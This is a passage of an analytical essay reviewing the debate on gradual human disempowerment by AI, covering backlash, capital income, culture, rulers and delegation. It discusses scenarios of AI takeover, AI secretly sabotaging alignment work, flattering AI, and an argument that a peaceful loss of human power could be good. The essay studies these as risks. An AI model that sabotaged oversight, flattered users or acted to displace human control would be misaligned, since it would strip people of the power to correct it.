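Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of reaction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he says that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that reinforces the risks but ignore feedback that would hinder them. He thinks such scenarios present people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly led to organised resistance.

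Jedlička first argues that people's response to AI will depend on what they think it is doing to them. A bank run works similarly. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whether or not the belief was true. With AI, if a company makes bad decisions and dismisses workers, the public may blame AI and demand regulation even though AI had little to do with it. Such beliefs matter politically once groups organise around them. Jedlička imagines two blocs, people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced, each defining itself against the other. He adds that the displaced may include skilled professionals, who could be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

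People may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it. This usefully adds to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which people mostly respond to losses that have already occurred.

His historical examples are less encouraging than they appear. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent in troops and the machines stayed. The Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830, may have achieved more. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that support for parliamentary reform rose in places close to the riots, which helped reformers win the 1831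 election and extend the vote the following year. In that case, people gained political influence because they had lost economic influence, the opposite of what we would expect if disempowerment were mutually reinforcing. But the rioters could frighten the government because it had few police and relied on local people to keep order.

Jedlička also cites the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, which succeeded for the same reason. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios still depended on them to write scripts. A strike would be much less effective if AI could write the scripts.

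Jedlička overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They discuss regulation, taxation and cultural norms against handing power to AI, describe revolution as a last resort that has long restrained governments, and say that it is "currently possible to intervene". But they mainly present such reactions as what people should do, whereas Jedlička expects people to react this way. The 2026 elections support his expectation, since voters turned against data centres without being prompted by a theory of disempowerment.

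Kulveit and colleagues respond to the prospect of revolt by arguing that AI could help a government stop protests early. That is plausible, but it describes a later stage, when AI already does much of the work of the police. The disagreement is largely about whether revolt comes before that stage. Resistance could change the outcome while governments still need people, but afterwards it might only justify more surveillance. Jedlička allows that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

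### Measuring the interactions

Kulveit and colleagues propose three ways to study whether losses spread: early-warning indicators for harmful feedback loops, historical research on earlier technologies, and analysis of AI's part in activities, such as lobbying, that turn one kind of power into another. They give no formula for any of these. Even the amount of money in lobbying and elections can be hard to establish. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that federal filings showed $50.8 million. The larger figure included nonprofit groups.

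Nobody appears to have measured how disempowerment compounds across the economy, culture and the state together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework even within military AI, and suggests that long-running studies might eventually detect it before its worst effects occur. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 to 1, much as the toy model rates influence, but only as shorthand. It does not specify how influence is distributed among people, and it notes that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Sahoo describes a cascade through all three systems over several decades, but only as a scenario.

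A convincing measurement would have to show that a loss of human influence in one domain contributes to losses in the others, not just that all three decline together. Researchers might compare regions where AI displaced workers early with similar regions where it did so late, and check whether people in the early regions then lost political influence faster than their governments' use of AI could explain. They would also need to record backlash and recovery, because counting only losses would make every case look like a spiral.

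## Whether owning and directing AI would keep people in power

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could avoid most losses of influence by owning AI systems and telling them what to do. Few losses would then be left to compound. In his account, owners would still have an income after wages disappeared, they would spend it on the culture they wanted, and officials would still command the state. Each step relies on AI doing what the people in charge of it intend. Davidson describes his notes as very rough and the product of a couple of days' work, but they drew detailed replies from Kulveit, Duvenaud and others.

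### Who would receive the income

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Firms eventually automate all the work that is essential for growth, but may leave some of the rest to people. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

To see why, suppose a simplified economy has L workers and enough computing power to do the work of Q more. Output is proportional to Q + L, so labour's share is L ÷ (Q + L). If computers can do the work of ten times the human workforce, labour receives about 9% of income. At a thousand times, it receives about 0.1%. Wages need not fall in this version, since labour's share shrinks only because other income grows faster.

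Kulveit is less confident about the wage. In a February 2026 essay on how economists model the world after AGI, he criticises the argument that people will always find work at which they have a comparative advantage. That argument assumes that an AI doing one job has to give up another. But its owner can start a second copy, so a worker's wage has to compete with the price of a copy. Kulveit points out that the theory could hold even if that price were one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. The trouble of employing a person could then make the labour worthless.

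Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. He argues that the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that their AI systems can invest it for them much as venture capitalists do for clients today. He sees no reason competition would make people hand ownership to AI, since an owner could let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds. Even if AI systems earned wages, he expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

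Duvenaud objected that the point about AI wages would also imply that corporations can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson granted that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs. Another reader doubted that taxes would work well, because an organisation of AI systems could disguise its consumption as a business expense.

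Kulveit questions what ownership would be worth. Investors might struggle to own a representative share of a rapidly changing economy. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who lived on capital would depend more on the state. And someone can collect income in a person's name without giving that person any say over it. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors were collecting customs by about the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but this is no longer really true.

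Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so a move from wages to capital income would not increase that dependence. Duvenaud replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer because, although both need the state's protection, people without wages would be much worse off if it failed.

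Duvenaud also pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter replied that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as strictly as people. Duvenaud thought the few AI systems inside the most successful companies could copy themselves and grow very quickly, but the commenter did not see why those systems would outgrow people who had the same access and their own AI help. The commenter seems right. Restrictions on investment mostly favor some people over others, so they are better evidence that power will become concentrated than that everyone will lose it.

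Davidson agrees that economic power would become concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. His compulsory endowment, from which people could spend only the interest, would give everyone else a lasting income. He would back the law with a strong cultural norm. But if people spent all the interest, the endowment would stay the same size while the economy grew. At 10% annual growth, their share of the economy would halve about every seven years. They could live comfortably and still suffer relative disempowerment, unless the law also made them reinvest enough to keep pace with growth.

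In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compared future owners of capital to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The history is more mixed, since some landed families grew very rich from coal or London rents. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small income forever. He worries that they would be the nominal owners of an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, which they neither ran nor understood, and that whoever did run it might stop respecting their claims.

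### Whether wealthy consumers would control culture

Davidson's argument that rich human consumers would steer culture assumes that their wants are independent of it. Kulveit replies that culture largely forms those wants. If he is right, people could own all the wealth and still spend it on things that AI-made culture had led them to want.

Kulveit's essay develops the point with the example of a five-year-old child. Economists usually treat preferences as fairly stable and somewhat self-interested, which suits most dealings between adults. But parents can change what a child wants, sometimes by coercion but often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new, and she will probably adopt their religion. She also knows so much less than adults that they could easily exploit her, which is one reason the law protects children. Kulveit thinks adults dealing with far more capable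 AI might be in a similar position, and might need laws that shield their minds from some kinds of influence. A commenter noted that liberal societies already have some protections of this kind, for example against addiction, and could perhaps stay liberal with them in place.

The comparison makes it plausible that AI could change people's preferences, but gives little evidence about which way they would change. Parents usually want their children to do well. Davidson would add that people will own the AI systems that produce culture and can choose what they produce. Duvenaud counters by asking why people already produce clickbait. A company that sells attention can use its own perfectly obedient AI to make whatever its audience finds hardest to ignore, which leaves the audience worse off because the AI serves its owner.

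Kulveit also challenged Davidson's confidence that people will copy those who flourish, arguing that even Elon Musk, the world's richest man, often holds ideas that are bad for him. Davidson replied that such ideas have tended to reduce Musk's influence, and that an idea that left him constantly addicted to his phone would not spread by imitation. Both could be right if imitation removes ideas that visibly ruin people but leaves many that harm them without lowering their status. Believing that AI should make more decisions might even raise people's status if it helped them make money.

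A reader of Davidson's notes was more optimistic for a different reason. The reader suggested that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI would end that scarcity of wit. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of what AI produced, their material might be almost as engaging as the other 99%, and people might prefer its message. But people would have to be able to find it, so the owners of the platforms would matter more than the number of writers.

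Davidson also doubts that culture could change as radically as the argument requires, because large changes often happen when an older generation dies, and people may soon live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the institutions that shape opinion. Most people could lose influence in a similar way at any age if AI took over those institutions.

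### How rulers could lose power

Davidson finds the political part of the argument hardest to believe. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence once states no longer needed their work. But he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose theirs too, if their AI systems were obedient and truthful. These systems would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate. With few parties dealing with one another repeatedly, each could punish any that broke an agreement.

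Kulveit rejects this picture for states and large corporations. He argues that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and that AI systems working for an institution would serve its interests. In his example of the US government, officials would end up approving whatever the AI systems proposed if those systems were loyal to the state in general. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

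Davidson asked why officials would not notice the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. There is also a possibility between Kulveit's two, in which AI systems obey officials within the law, as civil servants are supposed to, while courts and legislatures keep the power to overrule them. Competition might erode this arrangement, but Kulveit would need to show that it would.

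Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power becoming empty. Officials still do many things in the king's name that he has no say over. Hazell and Morris (2017), in *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left*, write that the monarch's powers have shrunk in every century since the Civil War, and that Elizabeth II had less power by 2017 than when she came to the throne in 1952.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose power seamlessly or subtly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, James II was overthrown in 1688, the American colonies won independence by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others.

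The objection is strong for the seventeenth century and weaker afterwards. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government. The new government could not command a majority in the House of Commons, and Melbourne returned to office in April 1835. No British monarch has dismissed a government since, and this change did not require anyone to threaten William's life. But in each of these cases the king lost power to other people, who had their own interests and could refuse to cooperate. The monarchy's history therefore shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, but it does not show that obedient machines could cause this or that everyone could lose power at once.

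A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues suggested how rulers might knowingly give up power. A ruler might accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would do as it pleased with his domain. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar deals, because anyone who refused might lose power too early to influence the long run. Even rulers who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division. Davidson replied that the ruler could leave his domain to an AI that represented his interests, so the scenario still seemed to require a misaligned AI. The co-author disagreed, saying that the ruler was making a real trade, giving up future power for present power.

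In another exchange, one writer expected rulers' own ambition to be enough to stop them from adopting a system of government that would disempower them. Another replied that competition would favour rulers who cared most about immediate survival and who felt powerful while AI made more and more of their decisions. In this scenario, rulers could get accurate information but would have little reason to look for it.

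### What "aligned" means, and to whom

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He guesses that total disempowerment with technical alignment solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation, and the guess would not make the risk negligible. If those other outcomes had a 20% chance, total disempowerment would have about a 2% chance. Davidson qualified his summary after a co-author complained that the comparison set too high a standard.

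The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still concentrate power. Davidson finds their argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while owners and officials kept it. Markets and cultural change could bring this about without a coup. People without capital or office would lose about as much power under either theory. The remedies would differ, though, because a small group could choose to share power only if it were still in control.

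Much of the dispute over misalignment is about how to define "aligned". Kulveit says that his scenario does not need misaligned AI if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI carries out what humanity would want after long and informed reflection. Davidson accepts the clarification but still disagrees, because if AI met even the weaker standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

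The weaker standard also leaves open whose wishes count. A commenter imagined asking a wise, harmless AI whether society was losing control. The AI answers that it is and that government needs massive reform, but declines to help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal. It offers mental health advice instead. The AI obeys the law and its developer without helping the citizen. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help if the people able to correct the AI wanted to and had the authority, but a citizen with no access to the government's AI could not correct it.

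Davidson's own best case for the thesis is a scenario that starts with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Using these systems gives companies and states an advantage, so people adopt beliefs that justify using them. They decide that AI projects are a fine use of resources, or that the world in 20 years is not their concern. Companies sell flattering AI because customers like it, and people treat warnings as attacks. A sensible minority invests its money and tries to keep control, but has to use misaligned AI to keep up. In the end, more than 99% of what the AI systems produce serves the systems' own aims.

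Governments in this story cannot easily make a deal to stop. To verify a promise, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other country would refuse for fear of leaking secrets. The story does involve mutual reinforcement, because economic pressure changes culture and culture changes what states are willing to do. Davidson finds the story coherent, but changes this large feel unlikely to him.

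He also considers a version of the story in which alignment is solved, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, companies know how to build truthful AI but stop offering it, because it makes the companies look bad and customers prefer to be told they are right. This version undermines his argument about rulers, which assumes they have honest AI advisers. He replies that AI must be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that this truthfulness might carry over to its other answers.

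Davidson doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times faster than people, could spend years working on alignment. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power. The co-author replied that people might know how to align AI and still not do it, because if the safer systems performed much worse, companies that used them would lose to competitors that did not.

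Duvenaud's forecast is closer to Davidson's than their debate suggests. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, society is gradually and partly disempowered before it fails at alignment, or an AI takeover happens much faster. Gradual disempowerment would still matter in that case because, as one commenter observed, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still depended on people.

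### Whether people can wait

Davidson would leave most work on the problem until later because he expects a slow decline to give people time to respond. If everyone were gradually losing power, they would also all have a strong reason to stop it. He thinks the dangers of a coup or an AI takeover need attention now, because either might become obvious only when it was too late to resist.

The backlash that Jedlička expects would support this view, but Davidson's best case for the thesis weakens it, because in that scenario people can see what is happening and most deny it or deny that it is bad. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination in place before people lose the power to build them. He concedes that progress on this is much harder than on ordinary AI safety research, and that hardly anyone opposes better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions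 that use AI and could withstand much larger changes than today's institutions were built for.

### Whether delegation is a loss

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that well-aligned AI could do better on every count, and that refusing to give it control might be a grave mistake. He compares leaving decisions to people, when such AI exists, to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions that someone wiser should make. Kulveit also compares people to a child, but one who could be led to want almost anything. In both comparisons, the child has no power to dismiss her parents.

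Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on the announcement of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, suggesting that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He said that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that people generally do not regret the decline of the aristocracy. The comparison is weaker for absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats' descendants kept their legal rights and could earn a living like anyone else.

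Duvenaud answers this kind of argument by saying that people should keep control and then decide. If they came to believe that other beings deserved most of the universe's resources, they could choose to give those resources away, and he thinks it would be surprising if the best future required everyone alive today to die or suffer. His answer leaves room for a great deal of delegation. A government could let AI run its hospitals or draft its budgets and remain in control, as long as it could judge the results and take the work back. Taking the work back would become harder as fewer people learned how to do it.
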